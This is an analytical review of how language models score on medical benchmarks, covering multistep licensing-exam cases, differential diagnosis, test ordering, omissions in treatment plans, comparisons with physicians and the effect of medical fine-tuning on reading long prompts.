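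adjusted score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing).

Blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100. DeepSeek-V3 scored 72.1 at the lowest level, 42.4 at the middle level and 19.4 at the highest.

These drops don't measure the effect of adding a patient, because the lowest level, which is meant to test knowledge, already includes MedQA's patient vignettes. The middle level has the same patients and the same facts, so the 30-point drop must come from the new format.

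Much of the fall at the top level comes from the scoring rule. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing, and a correct one earns the share of the tests in the patient's record that the model ordered. DeepSeek-V3 named the right disease in 53.6% of cases but ordered only 30.0% of the tests, and its combined score was 19.4. A model also loses points for leaving out tests that the hospital ran but the diagnosis didn't strictly need. Four clinicians tried a sample of 100 items, and their accuracy fell by about as much as the models' did as the levels rose, from 68.8% to 54.2% and then to 23.5%.

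In *ClinBench-HPB*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 3,535 multiple-choice questions about the liver, pancreas and bile ducts with 337 open cases from journals, websites and a hospital. DeepSeek-R1 answered 84.0% of the questions correctly but fully solved only 10.8% of the 50 hospital cases.

To solve a case fully, a model has to find every diagnosis on the patient's list, and the hospital patients had an average of 7.86 diagnoses. One patient in the benchmark had gallbladder cancer that had spread to the liver, along with gallstones, a pouch in the wall of the small intestine, air pockets in the lungs and hardened coronary arteries. A model that found the cancer but missed the pouch would fail the case. DeepSeek-R1 found 64.8% of the individual hospital diagnoses. If it had a 64.8% chance of finding each diagnosis, independent of the others, it would find all eight of a patient's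 diagnoses only 3% of the time. It actually solved a higher share of cases fully, probably in part because some patients have shorter lists.

That still leaves a difference between 84.0% on the questions and 64.8% on single diagnoses. The hospital cases were also about 16 times as long as the questions and had no answer options, so ClinBench-HPB can't show how much of the difference comes from asking about a patient and how much from the length or the lack of options.

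### Several questions about one patient

Caring for a patient takes several decisions, and an average over single questions doesn't show how often a model gets all of them right. Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, measured this with 189 cases from the Chinese licensing exams of 2017 to 2021. Each case is a vignette followed by two, three or four multiple-choice questions, for example on the diagnosis and then the treatment. There are 473 questions in total. Cha and colleagues ran the test in September 2025 and used three measures:

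- The **question pass rate** is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The **case pass rate** is the number of cases in which every answer was correct, divided by the number of cases.
- The **consistency gap** is the question pass rate minus the case pass rate.

| Model | Question pass rate | Case pass rate | Gap in points | Case pass rate expected from independent errors |
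|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 10.0 | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 13.5 | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 14.4 | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 17.9 | 64.4% |

The drop looks like evidence that models lose track of a case, but simple multiplication produces one of the same size. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and a mistake on one question makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. It will get two questions in a row right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, three in a row 73% and four in a row 66%. The study had 101 cases with two questions, 81 with three and seven with four, so this model's expected case pass rate is

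(101 × 0.81 + 81 × 0.729 + 7 × 0.656) / 189 = 77%.

That is 13 points below its question pass rate, although the model has no particular difficulty with cases.

Cha and colleagues did this calculation more carefully. They took each model's accuracy separately for cases with two, three and four questions, raised it to the power of the number of questions, and averaged the results over all 189 cases. The last column of the table shows the resulting expected rates. GPT-4o's actual rate was 65.6%, compared with an expected 64.4%, a difference of about two cases. DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from its expected rate, and was above it.

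The distribution of mistakes supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o's 78 wrong answers were spread over 65 cases, close to what independent errors would give. If a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong treatment, the mistakes would be expected to cluster in fewer cases. GPT-4o would have passed 59% of the cases if every mistake had fallen in a different case, and 87% if the mistakes had fallen in as few cases as possible.

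This is partly because Cha and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model never saw its earlier answers, even though a physician judged that 156 of the 189 cases contained questions that depended on earlier ones. A doctor who mistakes a blood clot for a muscle strain will go on to treat a muscle strain, but this test can't show whether a model builds on its own mistakes in that way or contradicts itself. Cha and colleagues list this as a limitation, but they also write that the models' performance declines when they have to answer "multiple interdependent questions correctly". Their results don't show any decline beyond what multiplication predicts.

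Two other findings in the study have the same explanation. The gap tended to widen as the number of questions per case rose, because each added question multiplies the pass rate by another number below one. The gap also fell from 26.3 points in the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to 13.5 in the largest, because the larger model gets more single questions right. Cha and colleagues take this drop as a sign that larger models are better at carrying their performance over to whole cases, but the smallest model already passed about as many cases as its accuracy on single questions predicts. It answered 74.4% of the questions correctly, which would give a case pass rate of about 48.4% if its errors were independent, and its actual rate was 48.1%.

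Doctors would show such a gap too, though Cha and colleagues didn't test any. If a candidate scored exactly the exam's 60% pass mark on these questions and their errors were independent, they would get every question right in only 29% of the cases. A low case pass rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than a newly qualified doctor.

### What a lower case pass rate means for a patient

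The case pass rate is still the more relevant number for a patient, because a correct diagnosis helps little if the drug is wrong. Small differences in accuracy also matter more as the number of decisions grows.

| Accuracy on each question | Three in a row correct | Five in a row correct | Ten in a row correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
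| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Scores of 90% and 99% are both comfortable passes on a licensing exam. But over ten decisions per patient, a model that is right 90% of the time makes at least one mistake in about two out of three patients, and a model that is right 99% of the time does so in one out of ten. The improvement from GPT-4o to the models of late 2026 therefore makes a bigger difference on whole cases than on single questions.

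The multiplication is only a rough guide to real care, where mistakes are neither independent nor equally serious. A wrong first diagnosis can lead to errors in every later step, or an unexpected test result can reveal the mistake in time to correct it. The case pass rate also counts a wrong answer about prevention as heavily as a wrong answer about emergency treatment.

A correct multiple-choice answer can also hide a mistake. In one question about a heart rhythm disorder, Luo and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the right drug after misidentifying the type of disorder.

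Asking all the questions about a patient in one conversation would show whether a model's early mistakes affect its later answers. The Japanese study did this with 40 sets of linked questions, 100 questions in all, but reports accuracy only for single questions. Even then, the exam's writers choose the questions and their order, whereas a doctor with a new patient has to work out both.

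## Working through a case from first findings to treatment

A doctor who sees the woman with the swollen calf first makes a differential diagnosis, a list of what could explain her symptoms, such as a clot, a torn muscle or a skin infection. The doctor then chooses tests that tell these apart, such as an ultrasound scan of the leg, and uses the results to reach a final diagnosis. The last stage is planning treatment, which includes checking whether she can safely take a blood thinner and whether she should stop the contraceptive. Researchers who score these four stages separately mostly find that models do best at the final diagnosis. They disagree about how weak models are at the other stages and whether doctors do any better.

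### The list of possible diagnoses

The lowest scores for any stage come from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026). During 2025, the study tested 21 general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, an online reference work for doctors. Each case unfolds in steps, and the questions at each step can have several correct options. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis. Yet every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* (2026), a statement by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study.

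To pass a question, a model had to name every correct option and no incorrect one. This is much harder with a list than with a single answer because the chances of judging each option correctly multiply, as with the case pass rates on the Chinese licensing exam. If a question offers eight diseases and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all eight right about 17% of the time (0.8⁸).

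Rao and colleagues also report each model's accuracy over all questions, which ranges from 81% to 90%. These figures fit the failure rates only if accuracy includes partial credit. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest stage on this more lenient measure, about 21 points below final diagnosis. Saying that models fail at it 80% of the time therefore gives a poor idea of the size of the gap.

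The study's summary score, PrIME-LLM, also looks lower than the accuracy behind it. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy on five types of question along the five axes of a radar chart, then divide the area of the resulting pentagon by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order around the chart are *a*₁ to *a*₅, the score is

(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

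A model that answered 88% of each type of question correctly would score 0.88² = 0.77. The published scores run from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, close to the squares of the models' overall accuracies, so uneven performance across the stages explains only a little of why the scores are lower than the accuracies.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, scored the same stage by almost the opposite rule. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert reasons aloud through a difficult real case from Massachusetts General Hospital. Two physicians rated each of the model's lists of possible diagnoses from 0 to 5. According to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on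 the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), a list gets the full 5 if it contains the right disease, whatever else is on it. Adding a few unlikely diseases to such a list doesn't lower its score, but the model would fail the question for adding them under the rule that Rao and colleagues used.

Success also depends on how much of the case the model has seen. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, CPC-Bench, from 7,102 of the journal's conferences published between 1923 and 2025. For one of its ten tasks, they split 377 recent cases into successive events, such as three months of symptoms at home and then a first hospital visit, and had the model write a new list of ten diagnoses after each event.

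| Cases | Model | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 teaching cases (Rao and colleagues) | 21 models | Every correct disease and no wrong one | Often below 20% |
| 143 journal conferences (Brodeur and colleagues) | o1-preview | Right disease anywhere on the list | 78.3% |
| The same conferences | o1-preview | Right disease in first place | 52% |
| The same conferences | o1-preview | Right disease, or a close or helpful one | 97.9% |
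| 377 journal conferences, first event only (Buckley and colleagues) | o3 | Right disease among ten | 27% |
| The same conferences, after five events | o3 | Right disease among ten | About 55% |

The low score after the first event is hard to judge without doctors' scores on the same task, since the opening of a case may contain too little information to suggest the disease. But o3 did make good use of new findings. GPT-4o started with almost the same score, 24%, but gained only 15 points over the same five events.

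Rao and colleagues attribute the poor lists to models settling on one answer too early. Their failure rate isn't evidence for this, because it counts a list with one disease too many the same as a list with only one disease. A good example of the problem comes from a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which a single language model plays five doctors with different jobs. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, retells the case. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth that eventually fell out. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve disease, ordered one test after another for it and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found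 scurvy.

One of the five "doctors" only looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. The researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that GPT-5 and o3 sometimes stuck with a first impression for too long. The scurvy case was presumably chosen because it shows the system at its best, so we can't judge from it how common the problem is.

### Choosing tests

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models work through a case, using MedR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,453 cases from medical journals. All the cases were published after July 2024, which reduces the chance that the models had trained on them. In 957 of the cases, the model must reach a diagnosis. It starts with the patient's history and physical examination and asks for tests. Another language model, playing the patient, returns any of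 the requested results that the published report contains.

None of the five reasoning models evaluated, all from late 2024 and early 2025, chose tests well by this standard. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, requesting 43.6% of the tests in the report. Baichuan-M1 had the highest precision, with 41.8% of its requests matching a test in the report. Removing the limit on rounds did not help. DeepSeek-R1's recall fell to 40.7%, and models often kept requesting results that they already had or that did not exist.

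A low recall is less serious than it sounds, because doctors order many tests that turn out not to matter. After a single round of requests, with well under half of the recorded tests, DeepSeek-R1 named the right disease in 71.8% of cases. When Qiu and colleagues gave it all the results, it reached 89.8%. The model's diagnostic accuracy was therefore about 18 points lower when it chose its own tests, and this difference is a more useful measure of the weakness than the recall.

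Models appear far better at choosing tests in the journal conferences than in MedR-Bench. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview which tests it would order next in 136 of these conferences. Two physicians judged that it picked the right test in 87.5% of cases, a helpful alternative in another 11%, and an unhelpful plan in the remaining two cases. But the model had already read the whole presentation, including all the results the hospital had so far, and only needed to suggest the next step, whereas models in MedR-Bench had to plan the entire investigation.

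A model can also reach the right diagnosis but order unnecessary tests along the way. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the Microsoft preprint that introduced MAI-DxO, turned journal conferences into an interactive exercise in which every test has a price. Working alone, o3 solved 78.6% of the cases with tests costing an estimated $7,850. MAI-DxO solved 79.9% for $2,397. One of its five roles tracks spending and proposes cheaper tests that would provide the same information. The difference suggests that much of the testing o3 ordered on its own was unnecessary, and that some of the weakness at this stage comes from how people set up the model.

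### Settling on a diagnosis

Once all the results are available, recent models usually name the right disease. Success rates are around 90% in both the MSD Manual cases and MedR-Bench. They are lower for the journal conference cases, which editors choose for their difficulty, and lower still for patients whom specialists have failed to diagnose.

Buckley and colleagues tested Dr. CaBot on 72 such patients, whose doctors had referred them to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme. Dr. CaBot lets a reasoning model, here OpenAI's GPT-5.4, search the medical literature before it answers. Given only the referral letter, it put the right diagnosis first in 35 cases (48.6%). But 46 of the patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so for them "right" means that the system agreed with the network's leading hypothesis. Some letters also mentioned the answer. In 26 cases where the letter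 did not, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight and put it first in six. Eight out of 26 (31%) is still impressive for patients who had already been through extensive testing, but it is much less than the 69% in the study's abstract, which counts any diagnosis in the correct broad category.

*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (2025) sorted by cause 928 wrong answers that seven models gave on difficult cases with stomach and bowel symptoms. Lack of knowledge was a common cause for the older models (19.3% of GPT-3.5's errors and 32.3% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's) but a rare one for the stronger models (4.2% of GPT-4o's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's). GPT-4o's errors came mostly from ignoring important clues (72.9%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came more often from misinterpreting clues it had noticed (54.7%).

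This is some of the best evidence that a language model can know medicine and still fail to apply it. The result differs from ChatGPT's on the Munich obstetrics exams, where most wrong answers contained a factual mistake, but those exams had mainly short questions and the model was older. Errors of knowledge and errors of application are not always distinct. A model may misread a clue because it doesn't know that the finding can occur in a certain disease, and a rater could reasonably call that a gap in knowledge.

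### Treatment, and what models leave out

Treatment seems to be harder for models than diagnosis. In the 496 treatment cases of MedR-Bench, models receive the full record and the correct diagnosis, but Qiu and colleagues still report lower scores than for diagnosis. Around 90% of the models' reasoning steps were factually correct. A more common problem was that the models left out steps recorded in the original case report.

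Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, found a similar split between understanding a case and managing it. Three senior heart surgeons wrote 15 scenarios with open questions, for example about planning an operation or handling a complication afterwards. Five other surgeons marked five models' answers on ten yes-or-no criteria, without knowing which model had written each answer. Averaged over the models, 92.0% of the marks for understanding the scenario were positive, but only 50.7% of those for patient safety were. The best model, o1, got 60.0% for safety, and the only specialised medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, got 30.7%.

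Those safety marks are unreliable. The surgeons' agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.08. It rose only to 0.13 after they had seen reference answers written by the first three surgeons. Whether a plan counted as safe therefore depended a lot on who was marking it. No surgeons answered the questions for comparison either, so there is no human score to set beside a score of 60%. More worryingly, after reading the reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their marks from yes to no, and only 2.6% from no to yes. They may have deferred to their colleagues' answers. But if the second marks are better, the surgeons had first approved a fair number of flawed plans because the plans read well.

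A plan can be unsafe without containing anything false. If a model recommends the right blood thinner for the woman with the clot and never mentions her contraceptive, every sentence is correct and she is still at higher risk of another clot. Researchers call this an omission. Xu (2026), in *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, defines it for answers that a grader checks against a list of required points. If *K* is the set of required points and *M* the set of points in the model's answer, then

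omission rate = 1 − |*K* ∩ *M*| / |*K*|.

If the list contains fever, cough and fatigue, and the model mentions only fever and cough, its omission rate is one third.

The study behind this definition analysed the errors of ten models, most of them Chinese medical models, on a Chinese benchmark called MedBench between June and December 2024. The abstract reports a "96.3% omission rate in critical reasoning tasks". This is the share of errors on complex reasoning questions that were omissions (858 of 891), not the share of answers with an omission or the share of required points left out. How often the models made errors is unclear, because one of the article's tables also gives 891 as the total number of reasoning answers, with an average score of 0.72. The number of errors and the number of answers could both be 891 if every answer lacked at least one point.

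Omissions are also likely to be the most common error when answers are graded against a list, since any incomplete answer contains one. One of Xu's examples is a question about the signs of intestinal tuberculosis. The model's long answer covers abdominal pain, diarrhoea, constipation, fever, night sweats and a lump in the abdomen. It counts as an omission, apparently because it doesn't mention anaemia, though few doctors would call the answer dangerous.

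Finding out which omissions matter requires judging how much harm each would do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this in *First, do NOHARM*, using 100 real cases in which a general doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Their benchmark also contains 1,000 variants of these cases. Specialists rated how much good or harm 4,249 possible actions would do, such as ordering a urine test or starting a certain antibiotic. The results, updated in 2026, cover 20 recent general-purpose and medical models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of even the worst system.

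More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the model failed to recommend a necessary step. A doctor who checks only whether the advice is correct will not catch these errors. Some were easy to prevent, because the general-purpose models did better when the prompt encouraged them to be complete.

Graders can miss omissions as well. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used two language models to grade answers to 60 clinical scenarios for harm caused by omissions. In 477 of the 551 answers where one grader found such harm, the other found none. Automatic counts of omissions therefore need checking against doctors' judgements. The tested models also gave more information when a doctor asked about a problem than when a patient did, so they sometimes left out things they evidently knew.

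### Doctors on the same cases

Doctors also start with poor lists of diagnoses and forget things, so these weaknesses don't show that models are worse than doctors. The most careful comparison, by Brodeur and colleagues, used 76 real emergency patients selected at random from a Boston teaching hospital. They took the text in the patients' records at three points: on arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is (triage); after the emergency doctor's assessment; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each wrote a list of possible diagnoses. Two other physicians marked the lists without being told who had written them, and nearly always said they couldn't tell.

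| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 did worst at the start of the visit, as Rao and colleagues would predict. But so did the physicians, and o1's lead over them was largest at the two earlier points. At triage, o1 had a good diagnosis for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. That sample gives o1's triage score a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 77%, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

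The physicians in this test read records and could not see or question the patients, which is how emergency doctors normally get much of their information. Several specialists made this point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the study does not analyse which patients the model got wrong. If the errors were concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms, a good average would offer little reassurance. Brodeur and colleagues themselves point out that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent a case is and where the patient should go next.

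The same study also found the largest reported lead of a model over doctors in managing patients. On five written cases with questions about the next steps, o1-preview's median score was 89%. In an earlier study, physicians who could use the internet and reference works scored 34%, and those who could also use GPT-4 scored 41%. The 55-point gap between o1-preview and the physicians without GPT-4 is suspiciously large. Graders gave points for items on a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, so a model that writes down everything it can think of will collect points that a doctor in a hurry won't. A physician who writes online as allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority". But GPT-4 alone scored 42% on the same cases, so o1-preview did much better than an earlier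 model that could also write long answers.

In two other experiments, o1-preview had no clear lead. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and physicians 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. It also did no better than experienced physicians, trainees or GPT-4 at listing the dangerous diseases that a doctor must not miss at triage.

An emergency doctor also has to collect the information. Hager and colleagues tested language models on this task in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), using the hospital records of 2,400 patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had one of four conditions: appendicitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder, the pancreas or pouches in the bowel wall. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were not reliable enough to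 manage patients on their own.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) used records from the same database, MIMIC-IV, and reported much better results. It tested MIRA, an agent, which is a language model that can carry out actions with software tools. In a simulated electronic health record, MIRA questions a simulated patient, orders tests, prescribes medicines and arranges admission. The cases cover eight conditions, including Hager and colleagues' four. MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 of these cases, compared with 78.1% for four fully qualified specialists working in the same simulation. A second group, made up mostly of doctors still in training, got 71.1%. MIRA also asked for a physical examination in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the specialists.

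Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of better models, because MIRA also had better tools and was tested on different cases. Eight common conditions are also a small part of emergency medicine. MIRA was weakest on two of the most ordinary ones, pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary tract infections (77.6%), although the doctors also found these harder.

The 304 journal cases in Microsoft's *Science* study are at the other extreme. 凤凰网 reports that MAI-DxO solved about 83% of them, while physicians who could look things up solved about 36%. That lead is a little over twofold, compared with the fourfold lead claimed in the 2025 preprint. The physicians were generalists, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Generalists would normally call in a specialist for such patients, so the 36%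 doesn't show how often a hospital would solve these cases.

Doctors do not yet get the full benefit of consulting the models. In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians write management plans for six cases each. The physicians scored higher when they could consult GPT-5.4 than when they had only conventional resources. But they exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, often left out its good suggestions, and still scored below the leading models working alone. The scoring again rewards complete plans, which favors models. But specialists had judged the missing actions worth taking, so the doctors' plans were not shorter simply because the doctors had better judgment.

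### Why the studies disagree

The scoring rule explains most of the conflict over differential diagnosis, but there are at least three other reasons why one group of researchers finds models unfit for use with patients and another finds them better than physicians.

One limitation of these studies is the age of the models. The MedBench tests date from 2024, and the newest models in MedR-Bench and the heart surgery study are from January 2025. Models have improved quickly between generations. On 70 of the journal conferences, GPT-4 listed the exact or a very close diagnosis in 72.9% of cases, and o1-preview did so in 88.6%. Rao and colleagues tested newer models but left optional reasoning modes switched off. Models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 on their summary score and the others 0.67, so this setting may well have lowered the newer models' scores. Even so, differential diagnosis remained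 the weakest stage for the newest models they tested.

Model performance also depends on how much the case material has been tidied. Journal conferences present real cases, but doctors have selected and ordered the findings. Buckley and colleagues measured a small part of how much this helps models by deleting the normal findings that a doctor had specifically looked for, such as the absence of swollen glands. The models then put the right disease first about two or three percentage points less often. In NOHARM, whose cases come from ordinary correspondence between doctors, every model did worse when physicians changed details that should not have affected the advice. Tidy cases therefore make models look better than they would be on a ward. They may make doctors look better too, and o1 kept its lead over doctors in the Boston emergency records, which nobody had tidied.

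The third reason is that some researchers score a diagnosis and others score a plan. A diagnosis is one answer, and a model that has read all the results will usually find it. A plan has many parts and no clear point at which it is complete, and the same patient may have several good plans. The recent studies still find serious errors in models' plans, even though models also outscore physicians on them. This is possible because a model can include more of the necessary steps than a doctor and still leave out one that the patient needs.

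## Long clinical texts

Most of the cases described so far fit on a page or two, but a patient's record can be far longer. For *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 976 pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. When doctors faced a decision, the record held an average of 479 laboratory results, 82 readings such as blood pressure, 25 notes, six ultrasound reports and three medication records, about 30,800 tokens in all. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes records of more than 100,000 tokens as routine.

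Long records are difficult for several reasons. Suppose the woman with the swollen calf had ten years of notes. Her contraceptive might appear only in an old prescription, far from the note about her leg. Doctors often copy earlier notes into new ones, so the prescription could turn up a dozen times, even after a nurse had written that she stopped taking it. A model would have to work out which entry is current. Staff also write in abbreviations and half-sentences, and the meaning of a finding can depend on its date. For example, high blood pressure that starts after the 20th week of pregnancy points to a different disorder from high blood pressure that was there before.

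Some of the length of clinical texts is repetition. *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (2026) tests one remedy, a codebook at the start of the prompt that spells out each medical code once and gives it a short label for use in the rest of the prompt.

Patients with long records tend to have more complicated illnesses, so comparing a model's accuracy on short and long records can't isolate the effect of length. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) divided records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens into four groups by length. One small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did much worse on the longer records, while others were less sensitive. But the groups contained different patients, so according to the article, the decline can't be attributed to length alone. Cai and colleagues' blank-space test changed only the amount of text and found no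 effect, but their vignettes were much shorter than a hospital record.

### An open-book exam

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning medical language models for enhanced long-contextual understanding and domain expertise*, used an open-book exam to test whether medical training makes a model worse at understanding the text in its prompt. The questions came from Chinese exams for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers, and had one or more correct options. Each prompt also contained the textbook information needed to answer. The model had to rely on that information and reply with only the letter or letters of the correct options. A model that understands the text well should therefore do well even without knowledge of the subject.

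Each of the six medical models scored below all five general-purpose models. Yang and colleagues then trained the medical models further on general, non-medical examples and repeated the exam.

| Model | Type | Score | Score after training on general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | General-purpose | 75.8% | – |
| GLM-4 | General-purpose | 68.2% | – |
| GPT-4 | General-purpose | 57.7% | – |
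| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General-purpose | 41.3% | – |
| DeepSeek (small version) | General-purpose | 37.5% | – |
| PULSE | Medical | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| DISC-MedLLM | Medical | 33.4% | 28.5% |
| WiNGPT2 | Medical | 32.7% | 38.9% |
| IvyGPT | Medical | 32.3% | 40.5% |
| HuatuoGPT | Medical | 11.2% | 16.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-II | Medical | 4.7% | 18.2% |

Yang and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning. Developers train medical models on huge numbers of short, similar questions and answers. Yang and colleagues argue that this fits the model's parameters too closely to that kind of text, and that medical terms displace the meanings of ordinary words. In their account, the model's attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the others, also shifts from distant parts of the text towards local patterns. General training data, by contrast, include long articles and conversations and require many kinds of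 answer.

They illustrate the problem with a patient who has blurred vision and numb hands and feet. The model sensibly suggests a blood test for diabetes. When the patient replies that last month's result was normal, the model suggests age-related long-sightedness, which would explain the blurred vision but not the numbness.

Yang and colleagues tested one implication of this account, that a larger share of general data should raise the score. They fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen1.5, a general-purpose model, on different mixtures of general and medical examples. They did not look inside any model to check the account itself.

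| Model (parameters) | Nine parts general, one part medical | Equal parts | One part general, nine parts medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 (1.8 billion) | 39.0% | 37.6% | 33.7% |
| Qwen1.5 (4 billion) | 52.5% | 51.1% | 49.5% |
| Qwen1.5 (7 billion) | 63.0% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen1.5 (14 billion) | 68.8% | 68.1% | 64.9% |

The mostly medical mixture gave the lower score at every size, by between 3 and 5 points.

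### Reading or following instructions

The exam was a poor test of reading long texts, because a model could read the text correctly and still score nothing. Yang and colleagues marked a reply wrong if it included an explanation instead of giving only letters. They published one question with the medical models' replies, about which signs at the back of the eye occur in tuberculous uveitis, an eye inflammation. All five options are correct. HuatuoGPT-II named all five signs in a few sentences and got no credit. Only WiNGPT2 replied with the right five letters.

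This explains how HuatuoGPT-II could score only 4.7% overall, when blind guessing would earn 20% on a question with five options and one right answer. Yang and colleagues argue that ignoring the instruction is itself a failure to understand the prompt. That is reasonable if a program has to process the answer, but a doctor reading HuatuoGPT-II's reply would have learned the right answer.

The texts were also short. The supporting text for the published question is about 300 words long in English translation. It consists of unrelated facts about HIV, moles, anaesthesia, a schoolgirl with mania and other topics, and several read like exam questions with the answers filled in. One sentence lists the five eye signs almost word for word as they appear in the options, so the model only had to find that sentence.

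Differences in size explain much of the gap between the two groups. GPT-4 and Qwen-max are far larger than typical open medical models. In the Qwen1.5 experiment, increasing the model's size from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters added about 30 points with either of the two extreme mixtures, several times the effect of changing the mixture. The fairest comparison in the first table is probably between the small DeepSeek model and PULSE, which are three points apart. The article doesn't give the number of questions, so we can't tell whether chance could explain that difference.

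The mixture experiment also suggests that medical fine-tuning doesn't ruin a model. Fine-tuned on a mixture with nine parts medical data, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 scored 59.7%, two points above GPT-4 and 25 above the best medical model. The six medical models must have scored lower for some reason other than their share of medical data, such as weaker base models or a different training method. Yang and colleagues report no score for Qwen1.5 before fine-tuning, so we don't know whether any of the mixtures made it worse.

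In a last experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on between 10,000 and 200,000 examples. The scores did not fall steadily, as they should have if narrow training gradually eroded the model's ability to read. They started at 57.6%, fell to 51.7% at 80,000 examples, rose to 58.7% at 100,000 and fell to 56.1% at 200,000. Yang and colleagues see a saturation point near 100,000, but the variation looks more like noise. Going from 90,000 examples to 100,000 changed the score by five points, more than the mixture did for this model. The mixture effect is small but probably real, because it appeared at all four model sizes.

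The general examples that helped were short, such as requests for a title for a one-sentence article or for four examples of language-processing tasks. Training on these is unlikely to teach a model to read long documents, but it could well teach it to follow instructions. The open-book exam is therefore decent evidence that narrow medical fine-tuning makes models worse at following instructions, but very weak evidence that it makes them worse at reading long records.

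### BRIDGE and the contrast with licensing exams

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark that uses text from actual care. It has 87 tasks in nine languages, 68 of them drawn from hospital notes and case reports and 19 from online conversations between patients and doctors. The tasks include choosing a diagnosis, listing every drug and dose in a note, assigning billing codes and summarising a hospital stay. The first version of the preprint covered 52 models, and the version published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026 covered 95.

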